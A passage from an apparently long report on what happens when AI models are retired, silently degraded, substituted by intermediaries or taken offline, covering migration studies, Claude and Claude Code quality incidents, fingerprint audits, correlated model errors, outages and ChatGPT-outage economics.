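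| DALL-E 2 and 3 | OpenAI | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim concludes that the notice period is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60 percent. The table supports this less strongly than that figure suggests. With OpenAI's notices of about six to eight months, 59 to 97 percent of migrations were late, much the same as with Anthropic's notices of two to four months. Only the one-year notice had a clearly lower share. It applied to the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants. Users had to rewrite code rather than just change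 a model name, which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged them to plan. A year's notice may well work, but one case is not enough to establish that.

A firm retirement date seems to make developers switch models at around the same time, even when it does not make them switch earlier. In the week after three of Anthropic's retirements, developers made 25 times as many of these changes as in a typical week before. There was no such surge for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose shutdown Google postponed from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers moved off it at a nearly steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July. Kim could not tell whether Google had switched the model off gradually or whether fewer of the projects depended on it.

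Most developers given 60 days' notice still migrate late, so if a provider had to withdraw a dangerous model within days, the lack of notice might not add many late migrations. But the minority who use the notice to migrate on time would lose that chance, and nobody has measured whether they run the more important services.

A late commit does not necessarily mean that a service was down. The two coders labelled 40 percent of genuine late migrations as production repairs, which fix something that people were using. They labelled another 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying of model lists. Combined with the 82 percent estimate, this suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after the shutdown.

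The study covers only public code and only developers who named the old model in a commit message. It leaves out companies' private code, where paying customers may give developers more reason to act early. It also misses programs that nobody ever repaired, and counting them would make the result worse. One of Kim's search terms, "model_not_found", is an error that programs return when a model is missing, so the search was more likely to find late repairs than changes made in advance. The 82 percent is therefore best read as an estimate for documented changes in public projects, and the share among commercial services could be much lower.

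### How programs failed

The most common failure was easy to recognise, because the provider's server returned an error indicating that the model did not exist and the feature stopped working. Anthropic's API returns a "404" error in this case, the same code a web browser shows for a missing page. One developer reported that every draft of a sales message had failed this way.

In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8 percent, the program hid the error. Programmers often write code that catches an error and continues with a default, so that one failed request does not crash the whole program. When a provider shuts down a model, every request to it fails and the program returns the default each time. Kim found programs that had sent users an apology as if it were the model's reply, returned an empty result or switched to demonstration data. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden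 Retriever" for every dog. The developer of another discovered that a feature had been failing silently for weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down. The 8 percent includes only cases that somebody eventually noticed and described.

Other programs kept failing after their developers entered a new model name, because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted. For example, many programs set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error.

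An intermediary can prevent such outages, but in doing so it hides the change. Make, a service for connecting business applications without writing code, handled two retirements differently. In March 2026 it redirected workflows that used several retired GPT-4 models to GPT-4.1. Make told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that they did not need to act, that outputs might vary slightly and that the menu might still show the old model's name. For two Claude models that retired in June, Make warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows would fail until customers chose a replacement. The customers moved to GPT-4.1 kept their service but might not know which model they were using. GPT-4.1 is also due to shut down, in January 2027.

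### Why such a small change came late

Developers had to edit source code in 94 percent of migrations because they had written the model's name into it, and in 26 percent of migrations they had to edit three or more files. Most changes were small. The table gives the median number of lines developers added, by how the program used the model.

| Type of program | Migrations | Median lines added | Made after shutdown |
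|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the model instructions only | 3,056 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 506 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 307 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 693 | 65% |

A fine-tuned model is one that a developer has trained further on its own examples. The results of that training work only on the original model, so the developer loses them when that model retires. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 migrations. Among the commits that the two coders confirmed as genuine, programs with agents, retrieval or fine-tuning needed a median of 224 to 411 lines.

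OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. It will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 14 January. Owners who want a fine-tuned replacement must start training it by 6 January, on another model that will itself be retired later.

Programs that needed six lines changed were at least as late as those that needed hundreds, so the amount of work does not explain why developers were late. They also had little difficulty finding a successor, because the provider recommends one. Some seem not to have known about the shutdown. Kim describes warning emails that went to whoever had created the account, sometimes a contractor, and developers who learned of a retirement from the error itself. The Australian operators had a similar difficulty with medical alarms, where the customer on record was not the person who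 relied on the device. Kim suggests that providers put a warning in the model's responses, where the running program would receive it. OpenAI now lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, but that helps only developers who have written a program to check.

Many developers try to reduce their dependence on one model by adding an abstraction layer, software between their program and the providers that is meant to make the model easier to change. Only 3 percent of the migrations took place in code that already had a layer, and 70 percent of those were late, against 72 percent for code without one. Developers with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without added 8, which does not support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the repair smaller. Programs with a layer may be larger, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a layer affects the size of the repair.

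Developers who had already been through a model retirement were no more likely to migrate on time. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 percent of migrations were late at the first and 73 percent at later ones, although repairs came sooner at later retirements, after a median of 22 days instead of 45. Only 8 percent of migrations that named a destination went to a different provider, and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first.

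Neither the theory of lock-in nor the theory of interchangeable models fits this evidence well. Most developers did little rewriting, as we would expect if models are interchangeable, but they still missed the retirement date. If the difficulty of switching had held them back, the programs that were easiest to change should have moved first, but they did not. For simple programs, the more likely obstacle is that nobody was responsible for watching the date.

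### OpenAI's shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI emailed developers 184 days before its largest retirement to say that it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and others on 23 October 2026. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, contains the email and the responses to it. The first version of the email mistakenly included a model that OpenAI was keeping. According to one developer, it also listed a model that had shut down in March, and gave the general name "gpt-4-turbo" without the dated version it referred to. Some developers objected to losing models they had spent a long time fine-tuning, and at least two said they would move to other suppliers.

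The shutdown went ahead on the planned date, according to *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), published four days later in the Brazilian magazine BIT. Batista warned developers to also check services bought from other companies, where the model's name can be hidden in a settings field. The article gives no count of failures. No thread title in the deprecations category of the OpenAI Developer Forum up to 17 November mentions a breakage from the day of the shutdown. Most of the recent titles concern models due to retire next, including a plea to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

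The quiet forum is weak evidence that little broke, because a developer who can repair a program in six lines has no reason to post about it. Kim finished collecting commits before the shutdown, but a repeat of the study could count the repairs. Many should already be on GitHub, since the median change in OpenAI's earlier retirements came 14 days after the retirement date.

### Whether the replacement behaves the same

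Once a program is working again, the developer still has to find out whether the new model does the same job. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested two upgrades, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 questions 50 times, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the model labels, the method found almost no such changes.

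| Upgrade | Test | Average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
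| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A developer who looked only at average scores would have accepted the first upgrade, although the answers to between 5 and 8 percent of the questions got reliably worse. Across all the comparisons, answers got reliably worse in 202 cases, but asking each model the question once showed a right answer turning wrong in only 87 of them.

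The drop in instruction-following after the second upgrade was almost entirely due to formatting. Under strict scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than its predecessor, but when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in layout, the gap shrank to 0.04 points. A customer reading the bank's chat window would hardly notice such differences, but the bank's software may reject a correct answer if it expects the reply in an exact form.

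Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because a question that every model always gets right cannot reveal a change. Several widely used tests were too easy for this purpose. A deployer whose questions are mostly easy should therefore expect fewer regressions than the table shows. The study covers only one provider's models, none of them adapted to a particular business.

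### Carrying instructions over to a new model

Most deployers have also worded their standing instructions, or prompt, to suit the old model. Findings differ on how well prompts carry over to another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy on a test of logical inference fell by 1.4 percent on average when prompts tuned for each of 11 models were given to the others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped in 31 of 49 pairings with another and hurt in 16. The model receiving the prompt can matter as much as the prompt itself. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that a shortened prompt from one Qwen model worked on none of five other models, while a larger Qwen model worked with a wide variety of prompts shortened for other models.

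Differences between older models could be large. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which the same examples, in the same order, gave 88.7 percent accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6 percent on another. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports a recent test in which moving the same stored information between models changed the rate at which agents stayed compliant under pressure by at most 3.3 points. The two experiments measure different things, so they do not prove that differences between models are shrinking.

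Two companies have described real migrations. One is Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration*, by Tursio employees (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), describes how the company built the software on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI retired with a year's notice. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI retired with three months' notice. The old prompts had passed all of the company's tests on the original model. They passed 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview and 98 percent on GPT-4.1, the next replacement.

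GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and guessed less about what the user meant. For example, when asked about "the last three months", it failed to put the results in date order. After Tripathi and colleagues added exact formatting rules and worked examples, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests. This restored the behaviour the company already checked for. To look for other faults, the researchers also wrote 110 new questions, some deliberately vague, based on customers' past queries.

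*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), by Casey, Roberts and colleagues at the software company Verint, describes how the team had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions for call-centre staff at dozens of client companies. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The team first excluded models that failed the company's checks on privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. They then excluded two open models from OpenAI that could not reliably produce the required format.

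To compare the remaining models, Casey and colleagues used another AI model to grade answers, and had people grade a sample to find out how often the automatic grader was wrong. On the company's own questions it accepted about 90 percent of correct answers but also 37.5 percent of wrong ones. If c is the true share of correct answers, the grader's expected pass rate is

pass rate = 0.905 × c + 0.375 × (1 − c).

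Each extra point of real correctness therefore raises the pass rate by only 0.53 points, so a 5-point gap between two models' automatic scores would correspond to a real gap of about 9 points. Casey and colleagues estimated that the open model Qwen3-32B answered these questions correctly 9.8 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 4.2 to 16.2 points, because it accounts for the small number of answers that people had graded.

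Verint chose two models to replace the old one, Qwen3-32B for most of the service and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for the parts that had to process files. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. Casey and colleagues tried rewriting it for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better on both test sets. Two of the automatically written prompts produced fewer errors on the company's questions, partly because the model more often replied that it did not know.

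This amount of testing seems to be unusual. Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages that Kim matched mention an evaluation or a test suite, though developers may test without saying so. Developers also have to repeat the work. Casey and colleagues report that a retirement happens about every 12 months and affects every product built on the retired model.

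## Failures that users and operators do not see

Unlike a retired model, one that keeps answering can get worse without triggering an error. The bank's customer sees an ordinary reply, and the bank's log records a completed request. Incident reports show that such faults have lasted for weeks. Audits show that buyers often cannot confirm which model they are paying for. A second model that a deployer adds as a check may make the same mistake as the first.

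### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In August 2025 developers complained on Reddit, X and YouTube that Anthropic's Claude models had begun writing worse code. Some suspected the company of cutting quality to save computing power or of quietly swapping models. In September Anthropic reported that it had found three separate faults in the systems that run the models, none of them caused by heavy demand, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

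One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this happened to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In another fault, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The last fault was a bug in a compiler, the program that turns written code into instructions for a chip. A language model picks each next word from the most probable candidates. The bug disturbed the step that finds those candidates, which lowered the quality of some of Claude Haiku 3.5's answers for almost two weeks.

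Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log the company kept during the incident, reports that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected between 5 August and 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. This is compatible with the 16 percent figure because that was a one-hour peak. But a fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If 2 percent of requests fail at random, someone who sends 50 requests has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer.

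Anthropic's internal checks at first missed the faults behind a drop in Claude's quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company identified them only after many users had complained. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and the symptoms differed by platform and model, so the complaints did not point to any single cause.

Tests also miss partial faults because small drops in score are hard to tell from chance. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent right on a provider's test of 1,000 questions. Chance alone can shift the score by a point or so. A fault that hits 2 percent of requests and spoils half of the correct answers among them lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.5 × 80 = 0.8 points, too little to notice. If the fault hit 16 percent of requests, the score would drop by 6.4 points, but the provider would see this only if the test ran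 during the hours when the fault was that common and on the same servers as customers' requests.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is strongest for the compiler bug, which a test of a single function might have exposed. A routing error is harder to catch with unit tests because it appears only when real traffic passes through the whole system.

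The models kept their names and version numbers throughout. A bank that had pinned Sonnet 4 to protect itself from updates would still have been exposed to the faults. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this "version drift", in which the provider changes how it delivers a model but keeps the same model behind the name. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Either can make an earlier audit out of date, and nothing in the audit's result shows this.

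### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

A similar episode followed in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but this time the faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Reasoning effort, in the first row of the table, is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

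| Change | In effect | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting after its tests showed that this made results slightly weaker and waits much shorter. A message in the program explained the change. Most users kept the new default even after further notices on how to raise it.

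The deletion bug was harder to see. Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic staff. When engineers tried to reproduce the bug, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause.

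The instruction to be brief capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3 percent drop.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It says it was able to find the problems because users sent in reports or posted reproducible examples. Some users had lost patience by then. Fortune (2026) describes cancelled subscriptions and an AMD executive who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

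In both years users noticed the faults before tests detected them, but these users were programmers, who can see whether code runs, use the model all day, and compare their experiences in public. A customer who asks a bank one question about a blocked card has no earlier answer for comparison. Faults could therefore last longer in uses that are less closely watched. Both reports come from Anthropic, perhaps because it is willing to publish them, and they are not evidence that its models fail more often than those of other providers.

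### Whether buyers get the model they asked for

In those incidents the provider ran the right model badly. An intermediary can also save money by running a different, smaller model under the same name. It can also quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a buyer could detect that an intermediary had substituted a cheaper model. They trained text classifiers to tell the output of four open models from that of their quantised versions, and the classifiers did about as well as chance. Standard tests barely separated them either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 percent on a test of general knowledge and its quantised version 77.8. Asking a model its name often fails, because the intermediary can instruct it to give another one. A statistical comparison of outputs detected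 some substitutions, but it did no better than chance when the cheaper version answered only a fifth of requests.

A buyer may have reason to care about a substitute model even if it scores almost the same as the original. Xu and Wu's tests of model upgrades showed that many individual answers can get worse while the average stays steady, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation may affect a model's safety.

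Auditors have since found better tests. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one often answers differently. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine services. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. In simulations, the method also caught 95 percent of cases in which the substitute handled 15 percent of requests. It requires access to the official model for comparison, but some buyers use an intermediary because they lack that access.

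Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used an even simpler test, which identifies a model by the spread of its one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44. The test has an error rate of 7.3 percent, so an auditor who checked 100 honest services would wrongly flag about seven.

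OpenRouter sometimes sends requests for one model to different hosts, which let Bruckner compare 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to run the same model. In ten pairs, the fingerprints differed more than those of the most similar 5 percent of pairs of different models. This threshold is low because some different models are closely related. However, the largest difference, between two hosts of a small Llama model, was well above the typical difference between unrelated models. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was indistinguishable from an openly available Qwen model. He does not allege fraud, because updated weights or permitted quantisation can also produce such deviations.

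The evidence of substitution is strongest for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to leading models where the providers do not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. In three popular services, 11 of 24 tested models failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical test questions correctly through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. These figures cannot be generalised to authorised cloud hosts. Readers of the 187 papers may believe they are learning about one model when another produced the results.

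An intermediary can also supply the right model but run it at a lower reasoning effort. Tests of a model's identity do not detect this, and the intermediary controls the usage figures that would reveal it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) therefore describes a test that sends a service the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the effort the buyer pays for and once at a lower effort. If the service secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The chance that the paid answer wins seven times in a row is then (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 percent, so a long run of wins certifies the service.

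Six of seven commercial intermediaries failed this test on at least one model. Some lowered the effort, while others raised it on requests for low effort, which increases the bill when the buyer pays by the amount of text. Failing the test is weaker evidence than a proven downgrade, because the method could certify only 20 of the 27 models on which its designers evaluated it.

All of these audits look for clues in the output. Cai and colleagues see more promise in chips with a sealed area that can prove which software and weights are running. In their trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3 percent when 64 requests arrived together. Buyers cannot install this check themselves, so it works only if the provider offers it.

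### A product with an undisclosed model

A deployer may also not disclose whose model its product uses. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

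Cursor had permission to build Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and that its own training had changed the results. Nobody has reported a fault that passed from one model to the other. But if researchers had found a hidden flaw in Kimi K2.5, a company using Composer 2 would have had no reason to think the warning applied to its product, because Composer 2, unlike Samsung's phones in Australia, did not carry the name of the part that needed checking.

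### How shared faults defeat a backup

A bank can keep a second model in reserve in case the first fails. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together. If each fails 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 percent of cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both. If p is each system's failure rate and β is the shared fraction, then approximately

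P(both fail) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both systems fail together is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11 percent. That is roughly eleven times the probability if they were independent, although neither system is less reliable on its own.

| Shared fraction of failures | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2 times |
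| 10% | 0.108% | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.503% | 50 times |
| 100% | 1.000% | 100 times |

Even in the 10 percent row, shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the cases in which both systems fail. A third system would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. Separate records of each system's failures do not reveal β, which is why FirstEnergy's backup server looked like protection until 2003. To estimate β, somebody has to compare the two records or find out what the systems have in common.

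### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

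A deployer may compare two models' answers and call in a person when they differ. In the first set, this check would miss about 60 percent of the cases in which both models were wrong. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A bank that replaces a weak backup model with a strong one therefore gets fewer errors, but a larger share of them may match its main model's errors.

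Later studies found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The vote included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. All 15 models failed on 1.6 percent of the questions, which is stronger evidence of shared errors. If their errors were independent, this would happen on only about one in 33,000 questions, even if each model got half the questions wrong.

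*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events make some correlation inevitable, among people as well as models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm used a language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Part of the difference is legitimate, because a good model should reject applicants who suit the job badly. Applicants whom the models misjudged would see 20 separate rejections and have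 no way to tell that they had been misjudged. Each firm would see only its own decision.

None of these studies measures β for a working service, because they used test questions or simulations. A bank could also reduce the overlap by giving its models different documents or by having a person check a sample. Still, the studies' results make independence a poor default assumption.

### Outages that stopped several AI services

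Two models can also share a network, a data centre or a supplier. On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI (2026) reports that service first recovered after about three and a half hours. The provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second disruption that lasted until the afternoon. A business that kept OpenAI's API as the fallback for its staff's ChatGPT accounts could have lost both.

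ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* lists Grok's outage as the longest, at 3 hours 37 minutes. Some users of Google's Gemini also reported trouble, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage. OpenAI blamed a routing error. The companies' explanations did not settle whether the failures had a common cause or were a coincidence, but the effect was the same for a deployer whose main and backup services were both down.

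These outages were easy to see, unlike the faults in Claude's answers. They exposed a dependence that customers might not have known about.

### The outages of November 2026

A larger cluster of failures followed in November, most of them outside AI services. Microsoft's email and office tools failed on 11 November. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

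The timing led many people to suspect a hidden connection. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the US government saw "zero" indication of a link or an attack. The companies also said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) blames decades of technical debt and underinvestment, and observes that big outages almost never turn out to be cyberattacks.

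AI had an indirect part in the NSA's outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the patches. Clayton said some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after patching. The agency said an internal network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are consistent if the maintenance included the patches.

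In that case AI had found a real flaw, as intended, but the correction caused the failure. Apple also attributed its outage to an internal update. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can use a flaw until somebody repairs it. A provider with a faulty AI model faces the same choice between a quick repair and a well-tested one.

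In *Outage Chaos*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mir (2026) instead blames reliance on a few cloud companies and calls for antitrust enforcement and rules that make services work together. Microsoft's outage supports this concern, since one company's defect interrupted work around the world, but the November cluster as a whole does not, because nobody has shown that the separate organisations failed because of a shared supplier.

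### What central hosting makes easier

When many customers rely on one provider, a fault can spread to all of them, but it is also easier to find and repair. A customer who gets an odd answer may blame chance or a badly worded question, while a provider that receives thousands of complaints can look for what they have in common, as Anthropic eventually did. If each of those customers had run the model on its own machines, nobody could have seen the pattern.

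Central control also makes a known fault in a hosted model quicker to repair. Anthropic withdrew its brevity instruction four days after introducing it, and OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 without asking them to install anything. Samsung's emergency-call update in Australia, by contrast, had to reach each phone separately.

The ability to repair a fault helps much less while the fault is unknown. The deletion bug in Claude Code took more than two weeks to fix, and most of that time was spent recognising and tracing it. A repair also changes only future answers. Code that a programmer accepted from Claude while a fault was present stays in the program until somebody checks it, and a bank customer who got a wrong answer may never ask again.

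Anthropic now plans to introduce risky changes gradually and watch them for longer. If a change reaches 5 percent of users first, a fault harms fewer people, and the other 95 percent provide a comparison. AT&T had no comparison group in 1990, when all its switches ran the same faulty update. But gradual release can make a fault harder to recognise from complaints alone. In 2026 the three changes to Claude Code reached different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. A provider therefore has to record who received which change and compare the groups itself, because users do not know which group they are in.

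## What happens to people's work when AI is withdrawn

Researchers have estimated how much work depends on AI by studying what happens when ChatGPT fails during the working day or a government blocks it. The average losses they measured are mostly about 10 percent or less. But the interruptions were short, and most happened in 2023 and 2024, before programmers began handing whole tasks to AI agents. Experiments on skill also point to a problem that develops more slowly, where some people do worse without AI than if they had never used it.

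### Why researchers study sudden losses

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the effect of losing a tool is easier to measure than the effect of adopting it. Early adopters may be more skilled or more motivated than others, so a difference in their output may have nothing to do with the tool. An outage or a ban affects all users at once, whatever their skill. Economists call this a natural experiment because it changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group alone, as an experimenter would.

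Suppose programmers' output falls from 100 to 90 in Italy after a ban, and from 100 to 96 in France over the same weeks. Italy's output would probably have fallen by 4 points without the ban, as France's did, so the estimated effect of the ban is the remaining 6 points.

This method misses some effects. A two-hour outage may end before anyone has to find another way to work. If users switch to a rival tool, the outage doesn't show how much they depend on AI in general. A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If one trader in ten uses ChatGPT and each of those trades half as much without it, total trading falls by only 5 percent.

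### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined US share trading during eight large ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with many institutional shareholders that trade often.

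For comparison, Lin cites earlier research on power cuts, which found that share turnover fell by 3 to 7 percent on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5 percent of US electricity customers. This doesn't show that traders need ChatGPT more than electricity, because a full ChatGPT outage affects every user, not a small fraction of them. The power figure also covers a whole day. An investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT to return can still trade that afternoon, so the day's total turnover might hardly change.

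Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines how individual investors traded shares during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each share during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, these investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and their number of trades by 6.3 percent. Some may have switched to another chatbot, so their reliance on AI as a whole could be greater.

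Volatility also fell by 9 percent during these outages, and share prices moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4 percent of price movements across the market, compared with 17 percent at other times. In He's interpretation, ChatGPT gives many investors similar answers and they overreact together. Cheng and colleagues also found that prices varied less during outages, but they attribute this to a loss of well-informed trading and conclude that ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. Neither study includes records of what investors asked, so the dispute is unresolved. If He's interpretation is right, withdrawing a widely used model does some good as well as harm, because it removes a source of shared error.

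### Three estimates of Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. Three papers compared programmers' public activity on GitHub in Italy with activity in similar countries, and their results differed greatly.

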